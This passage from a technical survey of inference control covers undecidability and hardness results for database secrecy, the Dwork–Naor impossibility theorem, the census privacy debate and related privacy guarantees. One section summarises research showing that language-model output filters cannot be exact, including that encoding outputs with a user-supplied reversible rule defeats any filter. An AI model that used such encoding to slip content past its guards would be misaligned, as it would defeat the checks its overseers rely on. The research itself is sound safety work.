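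For a single database, the user's knowledge is a finite set of equations, and standard methods can determine what follows from them. But a guarantee for the design has to cover every database the design allows, and Ishihara and colleagues proved that this general problem is undecidable.

Their proof uses a version of a puzzle known as Post's correspondence problem. The puzzle consists of numbered pairs of strings:

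| Pair | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 2 | 00 | 100 |
| 3 | 11 | 011 |

The aim is to choose a sequence of pairs, starting with pair 1 and repeating pairs if necessary, so that joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. The sequence 1, 3, 2 solves this example because both joined strings are 1011100. No algorithm can determine for every list of pairs whether a solution exists.

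Ishihara and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a database design. A chain of objects in the database can represent a proposed sequence of pairs followed by the string it is supposed to spell. One method checks the chain against the first string of each pair, and another against the second. Each returns an object of an "ok" class only if its check succeeds. The query under attack passes both results to a third method, which the user may call only if both are "ok". So the puzzle has a solution exactly when some database of this design reveals the query's result. A program that tries possible databases one after another will eventually find a leak if the design has one, but no algorithm can certify every safe design.

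The construction needs only one level of subclasses. Ishihara and colleagues conjecture that the problem is decidable if no class has any subclasses.

They also give a test that reasons about classes instead of individual objects and always finishes. For example, the test replaces "John's computer is mars" with "calling *computer* on an employee gives a computer". A design has finitely many classes, and every step makes the expression smaller, so the calculation must end. The test's worst-case complexity rises steeply with how deeply a definition nests calls.

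The class-level test can raise false alarms, but it never misses a possible inference. Whenever a user could infer a result in some database, the calculation finds a matching route between classes, so a query is secure if it finds no route. For example, the test correctly reports that *computer* is secure when the user may call only *location* and *office*, because no class-level rule leads from an employee to a computer. However, a route between classes may not correspond to anything a user could infer. In one example, an employee's supervisor is always a manager, and the user may look up the computers of ordinary employees but not those of managers. If the test uses a rough estimate under which a supervisor might be an ordinary employee, it wrongly reports that the user may learn the supervisor's computer.

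A detector is sound if it never approves an unsafe design. The class-level test is sound, although it raises false alarms. A detector can therefore guarantee that the designs it approves are safe relative to the modelled knowledge, even though the problem is undecidable. Undecidability rules out a detector that always finishes, never misses a channel and never raises a false alarm.

The class-level test gives no false alarms for some designs, provided that its estimate of the classes is exact. Ishihara and colleagues call a design linear if no variable appears more than once in any method's definition, and they define a linear query in the same way. When both are linear, an exact estimate is computable and the test is always right. The definition of *office* meets this condition because *x* appears in it once, but the query built from Post's puzzle does not, because it passes the same starting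 object to both checking methods. Repeating a variable lets a query compare two calculations on one object. Ishihara and colleagues proved that allowing such queries makes the problem undecidable again, even when the design is linear.

Even an exact verdict covers only what an attacker can infer by equational reasoning from the knowledge in the model. Ishihara and colleagues consider it impossible to formalize the attacker's whole "inference engine". They also concede that users may know or guess how a forbidden method works, for example from its name, and their model leaves out such knowledge.

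### Visible and hidden tables

Rules about which rows must exist are another source of undecidability. A template dependency is a rule that if a table contains rows that fit a certain pattern, it also contains a further row of a given form. Gurevich and Lewis proved in *The Inference Problem for Template Dependencies* that no algorithm can always tell whether one such rule follows from others. A user may know rules like these and reason from them, although the paper's "inference problem" has nothing to do with secrecy.

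*Inference from Visible Information and Background Knowledge* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2015) studies secrecy under such rules. A user can see some tables in full and cannot see the others. A background theory, a set of logical sentences, relates the visible tables to the hidden ones. The defender knows this theory exactly, so the only remaining obstacle is computational.

Their example is a medical database. The user sees a list of patients, while a hidden table records each appointment with its patient and doctor. Under the background theory, the list contains exactly the people who have appointments. The query is whether Smith has an appointment with Dr. Jones. No patient list can make the user certain that the answer is yes, since Smith's appointment may be with another doctor. But if Smith is not on the list, the user knows that the answer is no.

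Benedikt and colleagues use "positive query implication" for certainty that a query is true, and "negative query implication" for certainty that it is false. A controller that checks only for positive query implication would not flag this database. But certainty that a query is false can be a serious disclosure, for instance if the query is whether a certain building is guarded.

Each question has two forms. The instance-level form asks whether the current visible data allow the inference, and the schema-level form asks whether any data that fit the design would allow it. The answers depend on the language of the background theory.

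The most general rules in the study are called tuple-generating dependencies. Such a rule requires some further row to exist whenever certain rows exist, and both rules in the medical example have this form. Without further restrictions on the rules, all the problems in the study are undecidable, including the instance-level ones. The difficulty comes from rules such as "every employee has a supervisor, who is also an employee." Each new row can introduce a person not mentioned before, who then needs a supervisor too, so the chain can grow without limit, much as the counters did in the machine example.

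Benedikt and colleagues make the instance-level questions decidable with a restricted logic called the guarded negation fragment. A sentence in this logic may deny something about several items only if a single row contains all of them. The logic allows "a patient on the list who has no appointment", because the denial concerns one patient, who has a row in the list. "Two employees who have never met" is allowed only if some table already lists those two together. In this logic, any set of sentences that can be true can be true in a finite world, so one of the two parallel searches, for a proof or for a finite counterexample, always finishes.

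The procedure can be slow because testing whether sentences in this fragment can all be true at once takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. A method that needs 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps takes about four billion steps when *n* is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ when *n* is 10.

The cost also depends on the question and on how much data users can see:

| | Can the user be certain the query is true? | Can the user be certain it is false? |
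|---|---|---|
| With the visible data as they stand | Decidable for the guarded negation fragment, but possibly exponential in the amount of visible data even for simple theories | Decidable for the guarded negation fragment, and polynomial in the amount of visible data for very simple theories |
| With some data that fit the design | Decidable for certain classes of rules | Decidable for certain other classes of rules |

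The computation in the first row remains exponential even if the background theory and the query never change. An organization that keeps its list of rules short may therefore still find the work unmanageable as its tables grow.

For the schema-level questions, Benedikt and colleagues show that testing one database is sometimes enough, because if any data allow the inference, the simplest possible data do too. The medical example illustrates this for negative implication, since an empty patient list shows that Smith has no appointment. This test works for different classes of rules in the positive and negative cases, and the problem becomes undecidable again when the classes are slightly larger.

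The guarded negation fragment can express many practical constraints, but not the company's pay rule, under which two employees of the same rank, stored in different rows, never have different salaries. Functional dependencies like this are easy to reason about alone, but combining them with even simple rules that require new rows makes implication undecidable in general. A defender who chooses the fragment for its decidability has to leave out the pay rule, which Ames used. The computation then finishes, but K is again missing part of what users know.

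### Decidable checks that take too long

If the relevant knowledge is a finite number of yes-or-no facts and logical constraints on them, the defender can decide every question by trying all the combinations. With 60 facts, a computer that tests a billion combinations per second would need more than 36 years. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but they aren't guaranteed to be. Böttcher proved in *Inferring Secret Information in Relational Databases* that finding leaks from the answers to database queries and a set of Boolean constraints is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which no generally fast method is known.

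Functional dependencies are easier to check. A program starts with the LOW columns, adds every column they determine, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The table has finitely many columns, so the process ends quickly. Repairing a leaky design is harder, because each key must be classified at least as high as all the data that depends on it, with as little loss as possible. Ashby and colleagues report that Su proved this problem NP-complete.

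Suppose any two of rank, office and start year together determine salary, and users know enough sample salaries to exploit this. Hiding rank leaves office and start year, which still reveal salaries, so the designer has to hide two of the three columns. When there are more columns and only certain pairs reveal salaries, the designer needs to find the smallest set of columns to hide that includes at least one from each of those pairs. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

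A designer who can accept hiding more columns than necessary can use a fast method in this case. Whenever both columns of a revealing pair are still visible, the designer hides both. The pairs hidden this way do not overlap, and any solution must hide at least one column from each, so the method hides at most twice as many columns as necessary.

### Judging what a language model's output means

Filtering a language model's output raises the same difficulty, because the output can include programs and instructions. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function that passes every permissible string and replaces every other string with a permissible one, such as a refusal. A filter's rules can be syntactic, concerning the text itself (for example, whether it contains a word from a fixed list), or semantic, concerning what the text means or does. The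 paper argues that semantic filtering is undecidable.

The paper relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, if a set of permitted program behaviors includes some possible behaviors and leaves out others, no algorithm can tell for every program text whether the program's behavior is in the set. The difficulty is close to that of Bello's salary, since a program may reach a certain step only if an earlier calculation stops. Because a computer can recognize which strings are program texts, the set of all permissible outputs is also undecidable.

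Rice's theorem covers only what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies the theorem to AI alignment, points out that properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable. The theorem also assumes computers with unlimited memory and texts of unlimited length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs, outputs and memories are limited, so the undecidability result "does not technically apply". They add that judging what a program will do is still hard in practice, and give malware detection as an example.

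When outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a table could in principle list the correct verdict for each. The table would be far too large to build, since a model that chooses from 50,000 tokens (the units of text it writes in) can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different outputs of 100 tokens. Knowing that a correct table exists also does not provide a method for working out its entries.

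In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a guard as an algorithm that sees a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output, and a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings. They show that if the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard, which blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else, exists if and only if the policy is decidable. Glukhov and colleagues had already shown one direction of this for policies about programs.

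If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, they could be listed as exceptions to produce an exact guard, which is impossible. So a sound guard, one that never passes a forbidden output, must block infinitely many permitted outputs. This is also true when the guard is another language model. A guard that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

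These results count strings and do not measure how often mistakes happen. Amer and colleagues stress that the results give no positive lower bound on the average error rate, so a guard may still be accurate in ordinary use. However, a decidable policy doesn't guarantee a practical guard. They cite work by Ball and others showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters may not exist even where exact ones do.

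Undecidability is a reason, in some settings, to watch actions instead of judging text. A monitor that sees each action of a running program, and can stop it, can exactly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions without predicting whether the program will ever attempt one. Inference control has no equivalent, because the system cannot observe the step it is meant to prevent. For example, Ames can combine Bello's rank with the payslip at home, where a monitor has no action to stop.

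Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem does apply to outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its output with any reversible rule a user gives it, and that the user may have a rule that the filter lacks. They also treat an encoded text as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the recipient can recover it. Under these assumptions, any string might stand for forbidden content, so a consistent filter must permit either every output or none.

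More computing power would not help, because the missing information is about the recipient. Any output can reveal a secret to someone with the right prior knowledge, as with the canteen's opening time. The theorem does not account for how likely a recipient is to know a suitable rule, so it rules out a guarantee against every possible recipient but does not show that filters usually fail.

Amer and colleagues find the theorem consistent with their result that exact guards exist for outputs of limited length. Their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas the policy Glukhov and colleagues consider depends on what the recipient can decode. If a filter's designer knew which rules each recipient could use, the set of forbidden strings would be fixed and finite, and an exact filter would exist.

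## Dwork and Naor's impossibility theorem on auxiliary information

The canteen's opening time revealed Bello's salary only to a user who already held an odd piece of knowledge. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that, under fairly mild conditions, such knowledge exists for every useful release of statistics. They gave the full proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), after Dwork had published an earlier version of the result in *Differential Privacy* (2006). The researchers of the 1990s had argued informally that nobody can list what users know, but Dwork and Naor's theorem doesn't depend on how hard that list is to compile.

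### Dalenius's goal and Terry Gross's height

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without access. An owner who achieved this would not need to ask what users already knew about a person, because the database would add nothing to it.

Dwork and Naor use an example about the American radio host Terry Gross to illustrate why the goal can't be achieved. Suppose that exact heights are sensitive, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. A user has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little to someone who doesn't know the average. But if the database gives the average as 66 inches, the user can conclude that Gross is 64 inches tall.

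Deleting Gross's record would not help, because the inference works even if Gross was never in the database. This led Dwork and Frank McSherry to replace Dalenius's goal with differential privacy, which limits only how much one person's record can change the output.

### The parts of the theorem

The theorem covers both published tables and systems that answer queries. Its parts correspond roughly to those of the parable:

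| Part | Role | In the parable |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution D | What everyone knows in advance about which databases are likely | General knowledge about heights |
| Database DB | The actual data, drawn from D | The women's recorded heights |
| Sanitizing mechanism San | Turns the data into a release that is meant to be safe | Publishes the averages |
| Breach decider C | Judges whether a given string is a privacy breach | Accepts Gross's exact height |
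| Auxiliary information generator | Sees D and DB, and writes a string *z* | Supplies the remark about Gross |
| Adversary A | Sees D, *z* and the release | Hears the remark and sees the averages |
| Simulator A* | Sees D and *z*, but not the release | Hears only the remark |

The adversary or the simulator wins by producing a string that C accepts. Dwork and Naor require that a breach be hard to find from D alone, since otherwise there would be no privacy to lose, and possible to find from the database itself, since otherwise the owner could safely publish everything.

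The theorem is that for any San and C there are a generator and an adversary such that, for every D that meets certain conditions and for every simulator,

$$\Pr[A(D, \text{San}(DB), z) \text{ wins}] - \Pr[A^*(D, z) \text{ wins}] \geq \Delta$$

where Δ is a large constant, close to 1 in typical cases. So *z* is nearly worthless alone and almost always reveals a secret when combined with the release. The simulator makes the comparison fair. If *z* simply contained the secret, the simulator would win too, and nobody could blame the release.

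### Useful answers that are hard to guess

The theorem requires a definition of usefulness, because a mechanism that always releases a blank page reveals nothing. Dwork and Naor represent the useful content of a database as a utility vector *w*, a string of bits that answers a fixed list of questions about the data. A release is useful if an analyst can learn most of *w* from it and could not have predicted *w* beforehand.

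They measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value:

$$H_\infty(W) = -\log_2 \max_w \Pr[W = w]$$

If all sixteen 4-bit strings are equally likely, the min-entropy is 4 bits. If 1011 instead occurs half the time and the other fifteen strings share the remaining half equally, the Shannon entropy, which Denning and Morgenstern used, is still about 2.95 bits. The min-entropy is only 1 bit, because someone who guesses 1011 is right half the time. The difference matters because the proof uses *w* to hide a secret, and a string that people can often guess hides it badly.

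### Masking a secret with the useful output

The proof is simplest when the release reveals all of *w*, as a table of illnesses by age group might. Suppose *w* is 1011 and the secret *y* is 0110. The generator combines them with the operation XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ:

$$1011 \oplus 0110 = 1101$$

The user receives 1101 as auxiliary information. Applying the same operation again undoes it, so once the release shows that *w* is 1011, the user can recover the secret:

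$$1101 \oplus 1011 = 0110$$

Someone who has only 1101 cannot recover the secret. The secret is 0000 if *w* is 1101, 1111 if *w* is 0010, and every other 4-bit secret likewise has exactly one matching value of *w*. If all sixteen values of *w* are equally likely whatever the secret is, then 1101 gives no information about it. In effect, the generator has sent a message encrypted with a one-time pad, and the database later publishes the key.

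Real statistics are not uniformly random, so the generator first uses a strong extractor. This function takes *w* and a short random seed *s*, and produces a shorter string *r* that is almost uniformly random even to someone who knows *s*. The auxiliary information is then

$$z = (s,\; y \oplus r)$$

The adversary learns *w* from the release, computes *r* from *w* and *s*, and removes the mask. The simulator has *s* but not *w*, so *r* looks random to it.

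The secret *y* and the useful answers *w* come from the same database, so knowing *y* may make *w* easier to guess. Dwork and Naor therefore require *w* to be more unpredictable than the mask needs. For a secret of ℓ bits, *w* must have min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + Υ, where Υ is a margin that the extractor needs. They show that, except with probability at most 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, *w* still has at least ℓ + Υ bits of min-entropy for someone who knows *y*.

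To see why, suppose the exception were more likely than that. Someone could then guess *w* by picking *y* at random and naming the most likely *w* for that *y*. The guess at *y* is right with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. In the exceptional cases, the guess at *w* is then right with probability above 2<sup>−(ℓ+Υ)</sup>. Multiplying these two probabilities by the probability of an exceptional case gives an overall chance of success above 2<sup>−(3ℓ+Υ)</sup>, which contradicts the assumption about how hard *w* is to guess.

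### The size of the gap

Four small quantities determine the advantage of having the release:

- γ is the largest probability that the database contains no secret of length ℓ to reveal.
- μ is the best chance of producing a breach from the release without auxiliary information.
- ε measures how far the extractor's output is from uniformly random.
- 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> allows for the rare secrets that make *w* too easy to guess.

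The adversary wins whenever there is a secret to reveal, so with probability at least 1 − γ. The simulator wins with probability at most μ + ε + 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The gap is therefore at least

$$\Delta = 1 - (\gamma + \mu + \varepsilon + 2^{-\ell})$$

For a 20-bit secret with γ = 0.01, μ = 0.02 and ε = 0.001, the adversary wins at least 99 percent of the time. The simulator wins at most about 2.1 percent of the time, since 2<sup>−20</sup> is about 0.000001, so the gap is about 0.969. The standard extractor needs a margin Υ of 2 log₂(1/ε), or about 20 bits here. The useful answers must therefore have at least 80 bits of min-entropy, which a modest statistical table could supply.

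The guaranteed gap is smaller for a very short secret. A blind guess at a single 4-bit secret is right about one time in sixteen, so μ can't be much below 0.0625. With μ = 0.0625 and the same γ and ε, the gap is about 0.864.

### Noisy answers

An owner might add random errors to the answers to prevent the attack. The generator then can't predict exactly which version of *w* the adversary will see, and an ordinary extractor may turn two slightly different versions into unrelated masks.

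Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which also produces a public string that corrects small differences. Suppose the generator wants to hide the bit 1 and has the noisy answer 101. It writes the bit three times, as 111, and publishes 101 ⊕ 111 = 010. The adversary sees a slightly different noisy answer, 100, and computes 100 ⊕ 010 = 110. Most of these bits are 1, so the adversary recovers the right bit. Real constructions use better error-correcting codes and a further extraction step.

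The public string could reveal a secret if the generator computed it from the exact data. So the generator runs the sanitizing mechanism first and uses only the noisy answers, which were supposed to be safe to release. The gap has the same formula as before, although *w* needs more min-entropy to make up for what the public string reveals. Noise stops this attack only if it is heavy enough to also keep analysts from learning most of *w*.

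The theorem also holds when the adversary has limited computing power. If someone with the database can find a secret efficiently, the generator and adversary are efficient too, because they only have to imitate the sanitizer and an ordinary user.

### A contrived adversary

Dwork and Naor describe their adversary as "arguably contrived". Anyone able to write the string 1101 must know both the secret and what the release will show, and so could tell the user the secret directly. The theorem proves that a damaging fact exists, but it gives no probability that any user knows such a fact, so an owner can't use it to estimate how often real releases expose secrets. Like the informal argument of the 1990s, it rules out only a promise of safety for every possible user.

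Less contrived versions occur because people often describe one another by comparison. Suppose Diaz overhears a manager telling Bello that Bello earns 5,000 less than the department's average. The manager had no plan to attack the database, and Diaz can't work out Bello's salary from the remark alone, but can if the company later publishes the average. The proof uses a random-looking string to make the result general, but in particular cases an everyday remark can have the same effect.

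Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", and they explain why by comparing databases with encryption. A good cipher satisfies a condition much like Dalenius's, called semantic security. Roughly, this means that whatever an eavesdropper can compute with the encrypted message, they could have computed without it. Ciphers can achieve this because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A statistical database has no such key, and the analyst it is meant to inform may also be the adversary, reading the same answer.

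### Whether statistical inference violates privacy

Dalenius's goal may also have been too strict to be worth pursuing. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows this and hears that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. By Dalenius's standard, the studies have disclosed something about Mr. S.

Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, argue that this is not a privacy violation. Researchers drew the conclusion about smokers before Mr. S was born, and to call it a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises the same objection to any test that compares what people can infer before and after a release.

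Dwork and Naor signed the 2021 statement, which is consistent with their theorem. In the parable, the database provides only a general fact about Lithuanian women, and the information specific to Gross comes from the remark, so one can accept the proof and still hold that the database did not wrong Gross.

Bun and colleagues were responding to a study of the 2020 US census by Christopher Kenny and others, who predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names, addresses and census tables. Predictions from trial tables that the Census Bureau had protected with differential privacy were as accurate as predictions from the older tables. Bun and colleagues considered this a success. The method had learned how names, places and ethnicity are related, and its prediction for a person can change when that person moves house.

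Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation*, agree that accurate predictions don't violate differential privacy. They reply that it is only one definition of privacy, and that the Bureau had adopted it largely to prevent people from inferring individuals' race. They measured how often predictions were wrong with and without detailed census data:

| Names used | Errors without detailed census data | Errors with protected census data |
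|---|---|---|
| Last name | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| First and last names | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| First, middle and last names | 19.0% | 10.2% |

With last names alone, the census data removed more than half of the errors. Kenny and colleagues also quote a 2022 report that the Bureau commissioned from JASON, a scientific advisory group. JASON pointed out that being in the census is no secret, since the census includes everyone. It thought the risk that matters is an adversary using the data to infer a person's characteristics more accurately than they otherwise could, which is close to Dalenius's original concern.

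The Bureau's side defended the other comparison, between a release that includes a person's record and one that leaves it out. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An in-depth examination of requirements for disclosure risk assessment*, checked several measures of risk against a list of requirements. None met them all, but the with-and-without comparison met the most. Absolute disclosure risk, the total chance that an intruder correctly infers someone's data, met the fewest.

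Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, in their 2024 letter *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, called the officials' distinction between statistical inference and real disclosure a false dichotomy. The officials counted reconstructing individual records from published tables as disclosure, but reconstruction is also a form of statistical inference. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) criticizes the Bureau from the opposite direction. It argues that the census exists to allow inferences of this kind, so the Bureau had been too pessimistic about privacy and had no compelling evidence that it needed the new protection.

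Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Someone deciding whether to answer a survey wants to know what their own answers will add to what others can learn, while someone worried about discrimination cares how accurately a landlord or employer can guess their race, even entirely from other people's records. Han and Wang study the second question in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* and warn that accurate inference from other people's records can disclose private information.

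Inference control usually addresses the second question. Suppose the company publishes its pay scale, which doesn't mention Bello but reveals Bello's salary to anyone who knows Bello's rank. By Bun and colleagues' reasoning, the company has published a general truth and violated nobody's privacy. But if the company has classified Bello's salary as HIGH, a user without clearance who knows Bello's rank has learned a HIGH fact, even though the release was general.

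### The "no free lunch" theorem

Dwork and Naor's adversary needs a particular auxiliary fact about the database. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that knowing how the data are generated can be enough. Machanavajjhala (2012) taught this result in the lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. It concerns a secret with *k* possible values. They take one possible database for each value and assume that the release distinguishes these databases with probability at least 1 − ε.

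Suppose each of the chosen databases is equally likely and no others can occur. An attacker who knows this can guess the secret with probability only 1/*k* before seeing the release, and with probability at least 1 − ε after seeing it.

Suppose a company will close one of four sites, each equally likely. The choice is secret, but it determines how many employees get relocation grants: 100, 200, 300 or 400. The company publishes the number of grants with a random error of up to 40. A published figure of 230 is possible only if there were 200 grants, so an analyst who knows the staffing of each site can tell which one will close. Errors of several hundred would hide the site but would also make the figure almost useless.

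Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that nobody can provide both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arise. A common assumption is that different people's records are unrelated, which makes it reasonable to protect each record separately. Wu, Xia and He give a case where this assumption fails in *Information Theory of Data Privacy* (2017). If 100 descendants of an old man join a genetic database, they increase the risk to his privacy, whether or not he joins.

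Wu and colleagues instead assume that every adversary's total uncertainty about the database is at least *b* bits. They show that a mechanism can then prevent anyone from learning much about an individual. They consider the assumption realistic for large databases, citing Netflix's release of 100,480,507 film ratings, most of which nobody could find elsewhere. Each rating has at least two possible values, so someone who knew nothing about the ratings could have more than 100 million bits of uncertainty.

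But a user whose total uncertainty is large may still know the one fact that matters. Suppose a user knows that a friend's rating matches some yes-or-no statistic about everyone else's ratings. Knowing this removes about one of the user's 100 million bits of uncertainty, but publishing the statistic would still expose the friend's rating. A mechanism for a realistic value of *b* therefore has to blur its answers enough to protect against such users.

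### From statistics to other secrets

The secret in the proof is a string of bits and doesn't have to concern a person. It could be a ship's destination or the date of a merger, and the sanitizing mechanism could be a multilevel database that answers LOW queries. A LOW user, like the statistician, is both the intended reader and a possible adversary, and clearances don't distinguish honest LOW users from curious ones.

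The theorem applies only under certain conditions, mainly that the release contains enough information the user could not predict. A four-digit code takes 14 bits to write down. With ε at 0.001, the theorem needs about 3 × 14 + 20 = 62 bits of min-entropy in the useful answers. A detailed supply report might well have that much. A yes-or-no answer does not, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, although a single answer can still be damaging, as in the canteen example.

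The argument that a release is acceptable if it reveals only general truths is weaker for organizations than for individuals, because an organization's secret may itself be a general truth. A health agency wants the public to know that smoking causes cancer, but an army may want to hide the average readiness of its units, and a drug company may want to hide the average result of a trial.

Organizations do have one advantage over a census office, since they can often release less. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) calculate how much this helps. They prove a limit on how much a system can leak to a user who knows some correlation between a secret and apparently unrelated data, whatever that correlation is. If a system gives one of *k* possible answers, the user's chance of guessing a secret in one try grows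 at most *k*-fold, averaged over the answers. A yes-or-no answer can at most double it, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 for the four-digit code. Fourteen yes-or-no answers have 16,384 possible combinations, which is enough to reveal the whole code to a user who knows the right correlation.

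## Guarantees that do not depend on what the user knows

Limiting the number of possible answers doesn't require a list of what users know. Several researchers have looked for other guarantees that don't need such a list but let a system release much more. Because of Dwork and Naor's theorem, each of these guarantees must be weaker than the one Dalenius wanted or depend on an assumption about users.

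### Marks's criterion and the two ends of a chain

Donald Marks of the US Department of Defense thought that projects which put outside knowledge into an inference controller might be making the problem harder than necessary. In a 1994 workshop paper, which Notargiacomo (1995) published in *Research Directions in Database Security VI*, Marks argued that a controller needs to check only the two ends of a chain of reasoning. Suppose a user starts from a LOW fact A₁, goes through several facts that the database does not contain, and arrives at a HIGH fact Aₙ. If every step is a true if–then rule, the shortcut is true as well:

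$$(A_1 \Rightarrow A_2),\ (A_2 \Rightarrow A_3),\ \ldots,\ (A_{n-1} \Rightarrow A_n) \quad \text{give} \quad A_1 \Rightarrow A_n$$

The database contains both ends of the shortcut, so a program can test it against the stored rows without knowing the steps in between.

The arrow stands for material implication. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, and it can be true without a causal link between P and Q. A single row where P is true and Q is false therefore refutes it. If the stored rows refute every rule that leads from LOW data to a HIGH value, any chain a user builds from LOW data to a HIGH value must contain a false step.

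*Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that a job title may determine salary in junior jobs even if vice-presidents with the same title earn different amounts. Suppose Ames's company works this way, and has two sites:

| Employee | Rank (LOW) | Site (LOW) | Salary (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 4 | North | 62,000 |
| Bello | 4 | South | 62,000 |
| Cruz | 6 | North | 81,000 |
| Egan | 6 | South | 95,000 |
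| Faro | 6 | South | 81,000 |

The rule "rank 4 ⇒ 62,000" holds in both rank 4 rows. A controller that finds this rule can hide the ranks in those rows without knowing that Ames has a payslip. The rule "rank 6 ⇒ 81,000" fails because Egan has rank 6 but does not earn 81,000. So no true general rule about rank 6 lets a user infer a single salary from that rank, even if they have read pay surveys or talked to a union official.

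Marks (1996), in *Inference in MLS database systems*, turned the idea into an algorithm that groups queries and compares them to find such rules. Marks described the result as the first assurance that "outside knowledge does not assist in circumventing the inference controls".

This assurance covers only conclusions that are certain, so the criterion misses probabilistic channels. If 99 of 100 employees at rank 6 earned 81,000, the one exception would refute the rule that everyone at that rank earns 81,000, but a user who guessed that salary for a colleague at rank 6 would nearly always be right.

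It can also miss ranges. A search for exact salaries would not find that everyone at rank 6 in the table earns at least 81,000. Yip and Levitt, in *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, describe Marks's 1996 system as monitoring queries whose conditions have the form "attribute = constant". They list other ways to combine answers. Suppose a user gets the names of employees at rank 4, and then a list, without names, of all salaries below rank 5. If every salary on the list is 62,000, each named employee must earn that amount.

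The opposite problem is that the search also finds rules that are true only by coincidence. "Rank 6 and North ⇒ 81,000" holds in the table only because Cruz is the one person it describes. Marks expected the search to find many such rules and wanted someone to evaluate each one before adding it to the system. But the evaluator can't tell from the stored rows whether North really pays all its rank 6 staff 81,000.

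Keys are a more serious difficulty. A key is a value that identifies a row, and every row in Marks's model has one. In the table, the key is the employee's name. "Employee is Egan ⇒ 95,000" is true of the only row it applies to, so nothing can refute it. Taken literally, the criterion rejects every table that shows LOW users a key and hides anything else in the same row.

Several ordinary attributes together can also act as a key. Miklau and Suciu (2006), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, recall the case of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. A state agency had published medical data without names, and the voter list for Weld's city included names. The researcher Latanya Sweeney matched the two by postal code, birth date and sex. No one else shared all three with Weld, so she could identify his medical records.

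The controller could ignore rules that contain a key, but it would then ignore outside knowledge about individuals. Suppose a user has heard that Egan was promised a salary of 95,000 for moving to South. If the user looks up Egan's site and finds "South", the user can infer the salary. The general rule "South ⇒ 95,000" is false, because Bello and Faro work there for less, so a controller that ignores keys would approve the answer. The same choice arises for the 1996 system as Yip and Levitt describe it, because it monitors conditions such as "Employee = Egan".

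Marks's argument holds when the user's outside knowledge consists of rules, such as a pay scale, that apply to everyone with a given property. It covers gossip about a named person only if the controller hides names or everything that names determine.

### Miklau and Suciu's perfect security

A release that Marks's criterion judges safe can also become unsafe when the data change. If Egan leaves, everyone at rank 6 earns 81,000, so ranks that were safe to release before now reveal salaries. Miklau and Suciu's standard applies to every possible state of a database, so a release that passes once stays safe after such changes.

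They adapted it from Claude Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy, under which an encrypted message leaves an eavesdropper's beliefs about the original exactly as they were. Let S be the answer to a secret query and V the published data. The secret is secure if, for every possible *s* and *v*,

$$P[S = s] = P[S = s \mid V = v]$$

In other words, the secret and the published data are statistically independent.

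Miklau and Suciu show that a weaker standard, which requires only that publication leave every answer possible, is not enough. Suppose the secret is whether Jane works in Shipping and has a certain phone number. The published data confirm that Jane works in Shipping and that someone in Shipping has that number. Jane might still have a different number, but it is now much more likely that she has this one.

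To calculate the probabilities, Miklau and Suciu assume that each possible row is in the table with some probability, independently of the others, and that the user knows all these probabilities. For example, a company has two possible employees, Ames and Bello, and two phone extensions, 1 and 2. Each of the four possible rows is in the table with probability ½, so there are 16 equally likely tables. The company publishes the list of names and keeps the list of extensions secret.

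Before publication, the chance that 1 is the only extension in use is 3/16, since this is true of three of the 16 tables. If the published list contains only Bello, three tables remain possible, in which Bello has extension 1, extension 2 or both. Extension 1 is the only one in use in one of these three, so the chance rises to 1/3. The list doesn't include extensions, but having only one name on it makes a small table more likely, and a small table is less likely to use both extensions.

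Applying the standard does not require calculating such probabilities. Miklau and Suciu call a row critical for a query if deleting it from some possible table would change the query's answer. They proved that a secret is secure, whatever probabilities the rows have, exactly when no row is critical for both the secret and the published data.

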